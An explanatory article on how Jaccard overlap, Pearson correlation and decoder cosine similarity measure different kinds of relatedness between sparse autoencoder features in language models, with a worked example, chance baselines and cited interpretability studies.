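# Jaccard, Pearson and decoder cosine similarity as measures of relatedness between sparse autoencoder features

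## What are sparse autoencoder features, and in what senses can two be related?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into separate components called features. Many features are active on a recognisable subject, such as Arabic script or citations to a particular journal. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, and some resemble each other closely. Researchers commonly measure this resemblance with three scores. Jaccard overlap compares the inputs on which two features are active, Pearson correlation compares how strongly they are active, and decoder cosine similarity compares what they add to the SAE's output. The scores can disagree because each measures a different kind of relatedness.

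### From an activation vector to features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that many sparse autoencoder experiments use, the list has 768 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

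A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction across many entries. SAEs rely on this idea, and *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) sets out the assumptions: each concept corresponds to one direction, the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions, and only a few of the weights are above zero at any moment.

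An SAE tries to recover the directions and the weights. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector $x$ and computes a number for each feature $i$, the pre-activation:

$$p_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a vector of learned weights and $b_i$ a learned constant. An activation function then turns most of the pre-activations into zeros. What is left is the feature's activation $f_i(x)$, a non-negative number for how strongly the feature is present on that token. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from these numbers:

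$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is feature $i$'s decoder direction, and $b$ is a constant vector. If only two features are active on a token, with activations 5 and 0.5, the reconstruction is $b + 5d_1 + 0.5d_2$. Designers often fix every decoder direction at length 1. Without a convention like this, the size of an activation would mean little, because halving a feature's activations and doubling the length of its direction would give the same reconstruction.

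Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping the number of active features small. A feature's encoder weights $w_i$ determine when it is active, and a separate vector, its decoder direction $d_i$, determines what it adds to $\hat{x}$. Two features can therefore be active on similar inputs but have very different decoder directions, or have similar decoder directions but be active on different inputs.

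An SAE's full set of features is its dictionary, and the number of features is its width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Between 35 and 44 features were active on an average token, with little change as the dictionaries grew. An average feature was therefore active on about one token in 22 in the smallest dictionary and about one in 2,200 in the largest. Newer dictionaries are similar in scale. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for the Qwen models, has widths from 32,000 to 128,000, with 50 or 100 active features per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a much larger SAE, with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4.

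### Which activations are zero

SAE designs differ mainly in the activation function.

- In a ReLU SAE, the older design that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation is zero whenever the pre-activation is negative, and otherwise equals it.
- A TopK SAE, the design of Gao and colleagues, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets all others to zero.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens during training, and afterwards applies one fixed threshold to all features.
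- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.

These rules affect any count of where a feature is active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a feature whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present, and low but not always negative when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. TopK removes many of these, but it can also set a feature to zero on a token only because $k$ others had larger values there. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active feature and tokens with more than 80.

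A feature is active, or fires, on a token when its activation is above a stated threshold. Zero is the obvious choice, but Li and colleagues counted only activations above 1. A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it fires.

Feature splitting and feature absorption complicate any search for related SAE features. In feature splitting, one broad feature in a small dictionary appears as several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific feature has taken over its role. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe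 a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on the word "short", because a feature for that word adds the "starts with S" direction itself. Training for sparsity favors this because the SAE then needs one active feature there instead of two.

### Five senses of "related"

Whether two features count as the same depends on what one compares. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) lists decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output and explanations in words. The paper uses "latent" for an SAE's learned unit, which is called a feature here. Activation patterns include both whether a feature fires and how strongly, and separating these gives five senses in which two features can be related.

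Two features may be related in that they fire on the same inputs. Jaccard overlap is one way to score this yes-or-no comparison. "The same input" usually means the same token, but Li and colleagues wanted features that belong to the same kind of document, so they counted two features as firing together if both fired anywhere within a block of 256 tokens. A feature for opening brackets and a feature for variable names could then be closely related without ever firing on the same token.

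Two features may also vary in strength together, which Pearson correlation measures. Features that fire on the same inputs don't always do this. For example, two features might both fire on every French word, but one strongly on verbs and weakly on nouns, and the other strongly on nouns and weakly on verbs.

Two features can be related by having similar decoder directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a feature's activation, which measures how much the feature is in use on an input, from its decoder direction, which specifies what the feature represents. Decoder cosine similarity compares only the directions. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. These features should rarely fire together, but their decoder directions could well both represent something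 like "starts with L".

Two features can also be related by having the same effect on the model's output. This is different from having similar decoder directions, because later layers process whatever a feature writes. Suvorikova and colleagues show that two directions at right angles can produce the same change in the output if the later layers map both to the same result. The direct way to measure a feature's effect is ablation, which means setting its activation to zero, running the rest of the model and recording what changes. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) includes a small comparison for a wedding feature in Google's Gemma 1 model. Searching by similar effects and searching by similar decoder directions both found features for marriage, wife and husband. Only the search by effects found the wedding invitation, the ceremony, and the bride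 and groom, while only the search by direction found parents and siblings. The researchers picked this one group by eye, so it is evidence that the two lists can differ, but it doesn't show how often they do.

A feature's effects are also easy to measure badly. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs for two separately trained models and found a pair of features that both fired on abbreviations of the journal name PLOS One, with an activation correlation of 0.98. They then listed how much each feature directly raised or lowered the model's score for every possible next token, and the two lists correlated negatively. Both features strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next in such citations, but the rest of the lists was noise on tokens that were implausible anyway. When they instead measured each feature's effect on the score of the token that actually followed, features with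 similar activations generally helped with the same predictions.

Finally, two features may have the same meaning, in that one description fits both. A description is a hypothesis. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, distinguish descriptions of what makes a feature fire from descriptions of what it contributes to the generated text. These two descriptions can be very different for the same feature. One feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words such as "denominator". One researcher could describe it as a feature for "the" and another as a feature for mathematical nouns, and they could then judge different features to be related to it.

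The three scores are popular largely because they are easy to compute. Decoder cosine needs only the SAE's weights. Jaccard overlap and Pearson correlation require running the model on a body of text, but not intervening in its computation. Comparing features' effects requires ablations or an approximation to them, and comparing their meanings requires a person or a model to interpret every feature. A dictionary of 98,304 features contains about 4.8 billion pairs, so in practice researchers often compute one of the easier scores and hope that it is a good proxy for similarity in effect or meaning.

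### What researchers use relatedness for

One use of relatedness measures is to find duplicate features. Zhang and Wang hold that each concept should ideally have one feature, and they count features as redundant if their decoder directions are nearly identical. By that standard, two features can be duplicates even if they never fire on the same token.

Features can be grouped by a looser relation, without being the same feature. Li and colleagues clustered features by how often they fired in the same stretch of text and found, among others, a large group for code and mathematics. Cao, Do and Thai's *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead groups features by their role. It takes circuits, which are maps of the features that drive a model's behaviour on a task, merges similar features into bundles, and groups features that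 repeatedly end up in the same bundle.

Researchers also trace features from layer to layer. SAEs for different layers usually have separate dictionaries, so a feature's number at layer 7 does not identify the feature that continues it at layer 8. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ask a causal question about which features at layer 7 combine with an update computed inside layer 8 to produce a feature after layer 8. As they point out, decoder cosine does not test whether two features are active on the same tokens, or whether one changes the other.

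The remaining use is comparing whole dictionaries. Leask and colleagues asked which features of a large dictionary repeat those of a smaller one and which are new. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. Decoder cosine can be used for both comparisons because the dictionaries describe activations from the same place in the same model. It can't directly compare features from two different models, because their decoder directions belong to different spaces. Bricken and colleagues therefore matched features across their two models by comparing activations on the same text.

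These tasks all tend to end in a decision, so a researcher picks a score cut-off, the similarity above which two features count as related or matched. This cut-off is different from the activation threshold, which determines only whether a single feature fires.

### An example to carry through

The following sections apply the three scores to one invented sample of 1,000 tokens. Feature A is active on 20 tokens and feature B on 10, and they share 8. Both have activation 5 on 6 of the shared tokens, and all their other nonzero activations are 0.5. Features C and D are each active on 10 tokens, and they share all 10. On 5 of these, C has activation 5 and D has 0.5. On the other 5, C has 0.5 and D has 5.

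| Pair | Number of tokens | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | A = 5, B = 5 |
| A and B | 2 | A = 0.5, B = 0.5 |
| A and B | 12 | A = 0.5, B = 0 |
| A and B | 2 | A = 0, B = 0.5 |
| A and B | 978 | A = 0, B = 0 |
| C and D | 5 | C = 5, D = 0.5 |
| C and D | 5 | C = 0.5, D = 5 |
| C and D | 990 | C = 0, D = 0 |

Firing rates of 1 or 2 per cent are realistic for a small dictionary; the average in Leask and colleagues' 3,072-feature dictionary is about 1.4 per cent. An average feature of their largest dictionary would probably not fire in 1,000 tokens, so real comparisons use far more text. Droste and colleagues used 20 million tokens. The activations of 0.5 could be weak signs of a concept or false positives that a ReLU lets through, and a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds above 0.5 would have removed them. The table shows only activations, so it doesn't specify the four decoder directions,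 which are part of the SAE's weights.

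## What does Jaccard overlap measure?

Because Jaccard overlap treats each activation as a yes or a no, a pair of features comes down to four counts. If any nonzero activation counts as firing, features A and B from the sample of 1,000 tokens give this table:

| | B fires | B does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| A does not fire | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

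Write $n_{11}$ for the tokens on which both fire, $n_{10}$ for those on which only A fires, $n_{01}$ for those on which only B fires, and $n_{00}$ for the rest. Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires:

$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{8}{22} \approx 0.36$$

The score is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if they fire on exactly the same tokens.

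### Other scores from the same table

Several other measures use the same four counts. To cluster features, Li and colleagues tried Jaccard and four of these measures: the Dice score, the overlap coefficient, the simple matching coefficient and the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of two yes/no firing records.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, added two one-way measures. Each pair they compared had an upstream feature in one layer of GPT-2 Small and a downstream feature in the next. Sufficiency is how often the downstream feature fires when the upstream one does, and necessity is how often the upstream feature fires when the downstream one does. For example, a feature for Estonia in layer 2 had a necessity of at least 0.999 with each of two features in layer 1, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names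 connected with Estonia. The Estonia feature almost never fired without both of them, much like an AND gate.

The next table gives every measure for A and B, with A as the upstream feature. It also gives the highest value possible for two features with firing counts of 20 and 10, and the approximate value if they fired independently. In that case they would both fire on 0.2 tokens on average, since $1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.2$. Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the two firing counts and $N$ is the number of tokens.

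| Measure | Formula | A and B | Highest possible | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $n_{11}/(n_A+n_B-n_{11})$ | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Dice | $2n_{11}/(n_A+n_B)$ | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.013 |
| Overlap coefficient | $n_{11}/\min(n_A,n_B)$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Simple matching | $(n_{11}+n_{00})/N$ | 0.986 | 0.99 | 0.970 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}$ | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0 |
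| Sufficiency | $n_{11}/n_A$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Necessity | $n_{11}/n_B$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.02 |

Most of these combine the two one-way shares, 0.4 and 0.8. The overlap coefficient is the larger share. Dice is the harmonic mean of the two shares, and for rare features phi is close to their geometric mean. Jaccard is never higher than the smaller share, because its denominator includes the unshared tokens of both features. Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, so it ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard, and switching between them only changes the appropriate score cut-off.

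Jaccard leaves out the tokens on which neither feature fires because they would inflate the score, as they do in simple matching. A and B agree on 98.6 per cent of tokens, but two unrelated features with the same firing rates would agree on 97 per cent, almost entirely because neither fires on most tokens. Adding 100,000 tokens on which neither A nor B fires would leave their Jaccard score at 8/22. The score is also easy to interpret, since it means that both features fire on 36 per cent of the tokens on which at least one does.

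The 978 silent tokens do contain information, though. Suppose the sample had only 25 tokens, with the same 8, 12 and 2 in the other cells. A would fire on 20 tokens and B on 10, and independent features with those rates would also share 8 tokens on average. Jaccard would still be 0.36, but phi would fall from 0.56 to 0. This case is unusual because few SAE features fire on most tokens, but a Jaccard score alone isn't enough to determine whether two features fire together more often than chance.

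### Strength and the rate ceiling

Features C and D fire on the same 10 tokens, so their Jaccard overlap, Dice score, overlap coefficient and phi are all 1. Yet C fires strongly where D fires weakly, and vice versa. The two-by-two table records only whether each feature fires, so no measure computed from it can reflect this pattern.

Ignoring strength also lets weak activations dominate the score. A and B fire together at activation 5 on six tokens. On the other 16 tokens in the denominator, neither activates above 0.5. These weak activations keep the score at 0.36, even if they are false positives. An activation threshold between 0.5 and 5 would raise it to 1.

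Jaccard also has a ceiling that depends on the firing rates. Two features can share at most as many tokens as the rarer one fires on, and at least one of them fires on at least as many tokens as the more frequent one does. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two firing rates, then

$$J \le \frac{\min(p_A, p_B)}{\max(p_A, p_B)}$$

For A and B, the highest possible score is 10/20, or 0.5. A narrow feature that lies wholly inside a broad one therefore gets a low score. If a feature for Mondays fires only where a feature for all weekday names fires, and the broader feature fires seven times as often, their Jaccard overlap is 1/7, or about 0.14, although their overlap coefficient is 1. Feature absorption can lower the score further. For example, the "starts with S" feature and the feature for "short" may share no tokens.

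The ceiling is useful in a search for duplicates, because two features that fire at very different rates are not the same feature. In a search for broad features and their special cases, it keeps the scores of the relevant pairs low, so the one-way measures are better. For example, a necessity of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.4 suggest that B is mostly a special case of A, but the Jaccard overlap is only 0.36. Two features with equal firing rates could have the same overlap, but their necessity and sufficiency would both be 0.53, and neither feature would lie inside the other.

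The one-way measures can give unrelated features a high score when one of them fires often. The chance level of necessity is the upstream feature's firing rate, so if that feature fires on 90 per cent of tokens, its necessity score for an unrelated feature will be about 0.9. The overlap coefficient has a similar problem with very frequent features.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two features fire independently with rates $p$ and $q$. They fire together on a share $pq$ of tokens, and at least one fires on a share $p+q-pq$. The Jaccard overlap to expect is the ratio of the two:

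$$E[J] = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

Ecologists use the same score to compare where two species live, and much of its statistical theory comes from ecology. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* that this ratio is the exact expected value, provided that a sample in which neither species occurs is given the same ratio as its score. When both rates equal $p$, the ratio is $p/(2-p)$, which is about $p/2$ for small $p$.

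The chance level therefore varies as much as firing rates do. Two features with average firing rates would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.023 by chance in the smallest of Leask and colleagues' dictionaries, and about 0.0002 in the largest. An overlap of 0.02 would be close to chance in the smallest dictionary and about a hundred times chance in the largest.

The low chance level makes it hard to tell avoidance from independence. Two features that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens have an expected score of 0.005 if they are independent and 0 if they avoid each other, and no practical cut-off separates those values. Small samples make this worse. In 1,000 tokens, two such independent features would share 0.1 tokens on average and have a 90 per cent chance of sharing none. A score of zero is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if independent features would share at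 least about three tokens on average. That takes 30,000 tokens for these features, and about 15 million for two features that each fire once in 2,200 tokens.

When Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small, 86 per cent of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer. With 2 million tokens, the figure was at least 96 per cent. A Jaccard score near zero is normal, and it may mean that the features are unrelated, they exclude each other, or the sample is too small.

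A Jaccard score therefore has to be compared with a null, the score that chance alone would produce for features with the same firing rates. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) built a null by drawing 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, each the same size as the set on which the feature fired. He used it to check a count of "novel" features, those whose best Jaccard match in a reference dictionary was below 0.1. In the most restricted SAE, 85 per cent of features were novel by this rule, but so were 97 per cent of the random sets. Rarity alone can therefore produce low scores, although the real features still overlapped with the reference dictionary more than the random sets did. When a score is the best match from a search, the null must repeat the whole search, because the highest of several thousand chance scores is well above the average.

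### Significance tests from ecology

Chung and colleagues test whether an observed Jaccard score differs from chance. They subtract the expected value from the observed score to get a centred Jaccard, which is positive when two species occur together more often than chance predicts and negative when they do so less often. For A and B it is $0.364 - 0.007 = 0.357$. They give three ways to calculate how often independent records would produce a centred score at least as far from zero: an exact solution, an approximation for large samples, and a bootstrap that resamples each record separately to break any link between the two.

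Mainali, Slud and colleagues argue in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (2022) that centring is not enough. In their examples with 100 sites, the same Jaccard score of 0.6 indicates strong avoidance for one pair of species and strong attraction for another, because the species differ in how common they are. Dividing the centred score by its standard deviation gives a score where zero correctly means no association, but scores equally far above and below zero still don't mean equally strong associations.

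They propose a different score, affinity, which is the logarithm of an odds ratio. B fires on 8 of the 20 tokens where A fires, so the odds are 8 to 12. It fires on 2 of the other 980, so the odds there are 2 to 978. The ratio is 326, and its natural logarithm is about 5.8. Their estimator also holds the two firing counts fixed, which changes the number slightly. In the 25-token version of the example, both odds are 2 to 3, so affinity is 0, the correct value for independent features.

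The choice of score can reverse a finding. A study of plants on 16 Tuscan islands used Jaccard to compare two periods, and its conclusions contradicted the standard theory of island ecology. When Mainali and colleagues reanalysed the data with affinity, the trends with island area and isolation changed direction and agreed with the theory. In genetics, *Are you with me?* (2025) later applied both centred Jaccard and affinity to inversions (reversed stretches of chromosome) in a species of monkeyflower, because a score centred on zero shows whether two inversions tend to occur together or apart.

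Affinity is a good measure of whether two features are associated, but a poor measure of whether they are the same. If B never fires without A, affinity is infinite, whether B is a duplicate of A or only a tiny part of it. Affinity is minus infinity for any pair that never fires together, which is common for SAE features. In *CooccurrenceAffinity*, Mainali and Slud (2025) describe software that replaces these infinities with large finite values. They advise against treating those values as ordinary measurements, and recommend reporting the finite end of a one-sided confidence interval. Jaccard with a matched null seems better for identifying duplicates.

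Significance tests also overstate the evidence that two SAE features are related when the features fire in bursts. If A and B were independent with their firing counts fixed, the probability of their sharing 8 or more tokens would be below one in a trillion. That calculation treats each token as an independent draw, but a feature for code may fire hundreds of times in one file and never in the next. A stricter null would pair one feature's firings on each document with the other's firings on a different document, which keeps the bursts intact.

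Significance testing is also difficult at this scale. Across the 4.8 billion pairs in Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary, testing at the 5 per cent level would flag about 240 million pairs even if all the features were independent. Chung and colleagues recommend at least five bootstrap samples per observation, which would mean 50 million bootstrap samples for each pair in a sample of 10 million tokens. With that much text, even a trivial association can be statistically significant, so a test can't replace a measure of how large the overlap is.

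### Clusters of features that fire together

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used Jaccard overlap to study how independent SAE features are. They examined GPT-2 Small dictionaries with widths from 768 to 49,152, as well as dictionaries for Gemma-2-2b. For GPT-2 Small, they counted only activations above 1.5 to reduce noise.

They first compared how often pairs of features fired on the same token with the product of the two firing rates. The observed values were more spread out than independence predicts, with many pairs firing together less often than chance and some more often. Pairs above chance became less common as the dictionaries grew. Part of the overall fall in joint firing is expected because average firing rates drop in a wider dictionary, but the comparison with the product of the rates accounts for that.

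Clarke and colleagues then built a graph with features as nodes and weighted the edge between each pair by their Jaccard overlap. Most edges were very weak. The team removed all edges below a score cut-off, and searched for the cut-off at which the largest connected group had at most 200 features. Most features ended up isolated and the rest formed clusters, which were smaller in wider dictionaries. This difference in cluster size is harder to interpret than the comparison with chance, because the cut-off depends on the size of the largest group and so differs between dictionaries.

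A single artefact can also distort the scores. In the Gemma graph, many features fired on the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which created so much overlap that the search produced a very high cut-off. Clarke and colleagues had to exclude special tokens before counting.

One cluster of features in Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. It includes features for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "one of" feature fires throughout, and the "some of" and "all of" features both fire with it on "most of". The text tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. Jaccard overlap was enough to find the cluster, but it can't distinguish "many of" from "almost all of", because the same features fire in both cases.

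A cluster in GPT-2 Small contains seven features for the days of the week and one that links them. The linking feature fires together with a day's own feature when the day's name has no space before it, though viewed alone it looks like a second feature for Tuesday. The day features are connected mainly through this linking feature, since each fires only on its own day. Features with closely related meanings can therefore have almost no Jaccard overlap with each other.

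Features that fire together do not always combine. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of features for different uses of the word "how", such as asking a question ("how did you guys meet?") and stating a degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Several of these features fired together when the use was unclear, as in "how I train you". Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model may be keeping more than one reading open. The Jaccard score would be similar whether the features combine or reflect an ambiguity, so someone has to read the examples to find out why two features overlap.

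### Redundant siblings

A more recent use of Jaccard is to look for duplicates within a hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained SAEs with about 6,100 features on the internal representations of image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. They linked a general "parent" feature to a more specific "child" if at least 90 per cent of the child's total activation occurred where the parent was also active. This is a variant of necessity, which suits the task because a child can be far rarer than its parent. Children of the same parent are siblings.

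Siblings should resemble each other, but a similarity score for siblings would be highest if they were all copies of one feature. Grandien and colleagues therefore also computed each feature's Jaccard overlap with its closest sibling, and called the feature potentially redundant if the score was above 0.5. They tested a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct its input at several levels of sparsity at once. About 1,700 of the roughly 3,300 features in the CLIP hierarchy scored above 0.5, as did about 700 of the roughly 2,000 in the DINOv2 hierarchy. Other designs had much less overlap. For CLIP, the average score between siblings was 0.32 in the Matryoshka SAE and 0.02 in a standard TopK SAE.

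A Jaccard cut-off of 0.5 is lenient for calling features duplicates. Two features that fire equally often reach it when they share two thirds of the images they fire on, so a third of each feature's images may not activate the other. The cut-off also misses some near-copies, because a pair can't reach it if one feature fires less than half as often as the other.

Siblings also overlap more by chance than other pairs do, because both fire mostly where their parent does. Suppose a parent fires on 3 per cent of images and each of two children fires on 2 per cent, only when the parent does. If the children are independent within the parent's images, each fires on two thirds of them, and their expected Jaccard overlap is 0.5. Assuming independence across the whole dataset would give 0.01. This difference may explain some of the flagged pairs, which were concentrated in the lower levels of the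 hierarchy, where parents more often fire together with at least one child. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that very similar features are hard to tell from redundant ones at those levels. Shuffling each child's activations only among its parent's images would show how much of the overlap comes from the shared parent.

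## What does the correlation of activations measure?

Pearson correlation uses the strengths that Jaccard overlap discards. It measures how closely the activations of two features follow a straight-line relation across all tokens in a sample, including those on which both are zero. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two activations on token $t$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means, the score is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations:

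$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the two features' activations lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. It is undefined if either feature's activation never varies, usually because the feature never fires in the sample.

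### Computing it from running sums

The formula seems to require every activation to be kept until the means are known. It can be rearranged so that only the number of tokens $N$ and five sums are needed. Write $S_x$ and $S_y$ for the sums of the activations, $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$ for the sums of their squares, and $S_{xy}$ for the sum of their products:

$$r = \frac{N S_{xy} - S_x S_y}{\sqrt{N S_{xx} - S_x^2}\,\sqrt{N S_{yy} - S_y^2}}$$

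A program can read the text in batches, add each batch to the sums and discard the activations. Balcells and colleagues had to do this, in batches of 4,096 tokens, because their dictionaries produced about 3 trillion activations on 10 million tokens. The sums of products take up most of the memory, since every pair of features needs its own $S_{xy}$. Two neighbouring layers with 24,576 features each need about 604 million of these sums.

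For the sample of 1,000 tokens, the sums are:

| Pair | $S_x$ | $S_y$ | $S_{xx}$ | $S_{yy}$ | $S_{xy}$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37 | 32 | 153.5 | 151 | 150.5 | 0.99 |
| C and D | 27.5 | 27.5 | 126.25 | 126.25 | 25 | 0.19 |

This reverses the order that Jaccard gave, which was 0.36 for A and B and 1 for C and D.

The correlation between A and B depends mostly on the six tokens on which both have activation 5. Each of these adds 25 to $S_{xy}$, while a token on which both have activation 0.5 adds only 0.25, so the six strong tokens contribute 150 of the total 150.5. Setting every weak activation to zero would raise the correlation only from 0.99 to 1, whereas deleting the six strong tokens would lower it to 0.26.

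A positive correlation between two sparse features doesn't mean that their strengths rise together where both fire. C and D fire on the same ten tokens, and D is weak whenever C is strong, so their correlation on those tokens alone is −1. Over the whole sample it is +0.19, because both are zero on the other 990 tokens.

### The link to the phi coefficient

Suppose each feature always fires at the same strength, so that A's activation is always 0 or 5 and B's is always 0 or 2. Each activation record is then a yes/no firing record multiplied by a constant. Multiplying a feature's activations by a positive constant changes its covariance with the other feature and its own standard deviation by the same factor, so the constant cancels. The correlation of the activations therefore equals the correlation of the two firing records, which is phi.

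Any difference between Pearson and phi therefore comes from variation in strength. For A and B, phi is 0.56 and Pearson is 0.99, because whenever only one of them fires, it fires weakly. For C and D, phi is 1 and Pearson is 0.19, because they fire on the same tokens but differ in how strongly they fire on each one.

### Centred and uncentred correlation

Some researchers leave out the subtraction of the means. The result is the uncentred correlation:

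$$u = \frac{S_{xy}}{\sqrt{S_{xx}\,S_{yy}}}$$

This measure is the cosine of the angle between the two features' activation records, and it lies between 0 and 1 because activations are never negative. Balcells and colleagues advise against calling it cosine similarity, since it does not measure the angle between decoder directions.

To see how far the two versions can differ, let $m_x$ be the mean of a feature's activations divided by their root mean square, $\sqrt{S_{xx}/N}$. Then

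$$r = \frac{u - m_x m_y}{\sqrt{(1-m_x^2)(1-m_y^2)}}$$

The value of $m_x^2$ is never larger than the feature's firing rate, so the correction is tiny when both features fire rarely. For A and B, the uncentred and centred scores both round to 0.989. For C and D, the uncentred score is 0.198 and the centred score is 0.193.

Pearson and uncentred correlation diverge for dense features. Two features that fire independently on half of all tokens, each at a fixed strength, have a Pearson correlation of 0 and an uncentred correlation of 0.5. Suvorikova and colleagues report both scores for some very small SAEs, in which 16 of 64 features are active on each token. When they paired the features of separately trained SAEs one to one, the average similarity was 0.57 uncentred and 0.48 with Pearson. Pearson seems the safer choice for dense features, because a score of zero still means no linear association.

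The uncentred correlation makes the effect of feature splitting easy to calculate. Suppose a broad feature in one dictionary corresponds to several narrow ones in another, each of which copies the broad feature's activations on part of the text. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the correlation between the broad feature and a narrow one is the square root of the share of the broad feature's total squared activation that the narrow one covers. A Monday feature that covers a seventh of a weekday feature would score 0.38, compared with a Jaccard overlap of about 0.14. Similarly, in absorption, a general feature that loses a quarter of its squared activation to a more specific feature still scores 0.87 with an intact version of itself.

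A feature that is a special case of another therefore also has a low correlation with it, though the correlation is higher than their Jaccard similarity. Bricken and colleagues used a masked version of correlation to trace how features split. They computed the uncentred correlation on only the tokens where one feature fired, repeated this for the tokens where the other fired, and kept the larger value. The Monday and weekday features would score 1 on this measure. It is the counterpart of the overlap coefficient, but it also takes activation strengths into account.

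### Features with different scales and from different models

Rescaling a feature doesn't change its Pearson correlations, so they can be used to compare features whose activations are on different scales. Balcells and colleagues found that the highest activation varied widely between features, so a fixed activation threshold could remove all of one feature's activations and barely affect another's. Pearson correlation needs no threshold, and weak false positives usually add little to it.

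Bricken and colleagues also used this correlation in 2023 to match features across their two models, which differed only in their random starting values. They ran both models on 40,960,000 tokens and, for each feature in the first dictionary, found the most correlated feature in the second. The correlation with the best match was 0.91 for an Arabic script feature, 0.92 for a DNA sequence feature, 0.92 for a Hebrew feature and 0.85 for a base64 feature.

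Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to analyse, so the figures for the whole dictionary are more informative. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for the models' neurons. This comparison slightly favours the features, since each had about eight times as many candidate matches as a neuron. Of the 4,096 features, the analysis also left out 168 that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired less than once in a million.

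The method is still in use. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, counted features from different SAEs as matching if their correlation was at least 0.7.

### A few large values can decide the score

Correlation's sensitivity to strong activations helps with A and B, but it can also mislead. If the sample gains one token on which A has activation 50 and B has 0, their correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.23, while their Jaccard overlap only changes from 8/22 to 8/23. If C and D both have activation 50 on the extra token, their correlation rises from 0.19 to 0.96.

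Language models do produce such extreme values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly on the first token of a text, and the 62 features that reconstruct most of this signal fire almost only there. The paper tests measures of SAE quality and does not correlate features with each other. But Pearson correlation depends on squares and products of activations, so two features that are both extremely strong on first tokens would correlate highly almost regardless of what they do elsewhere.

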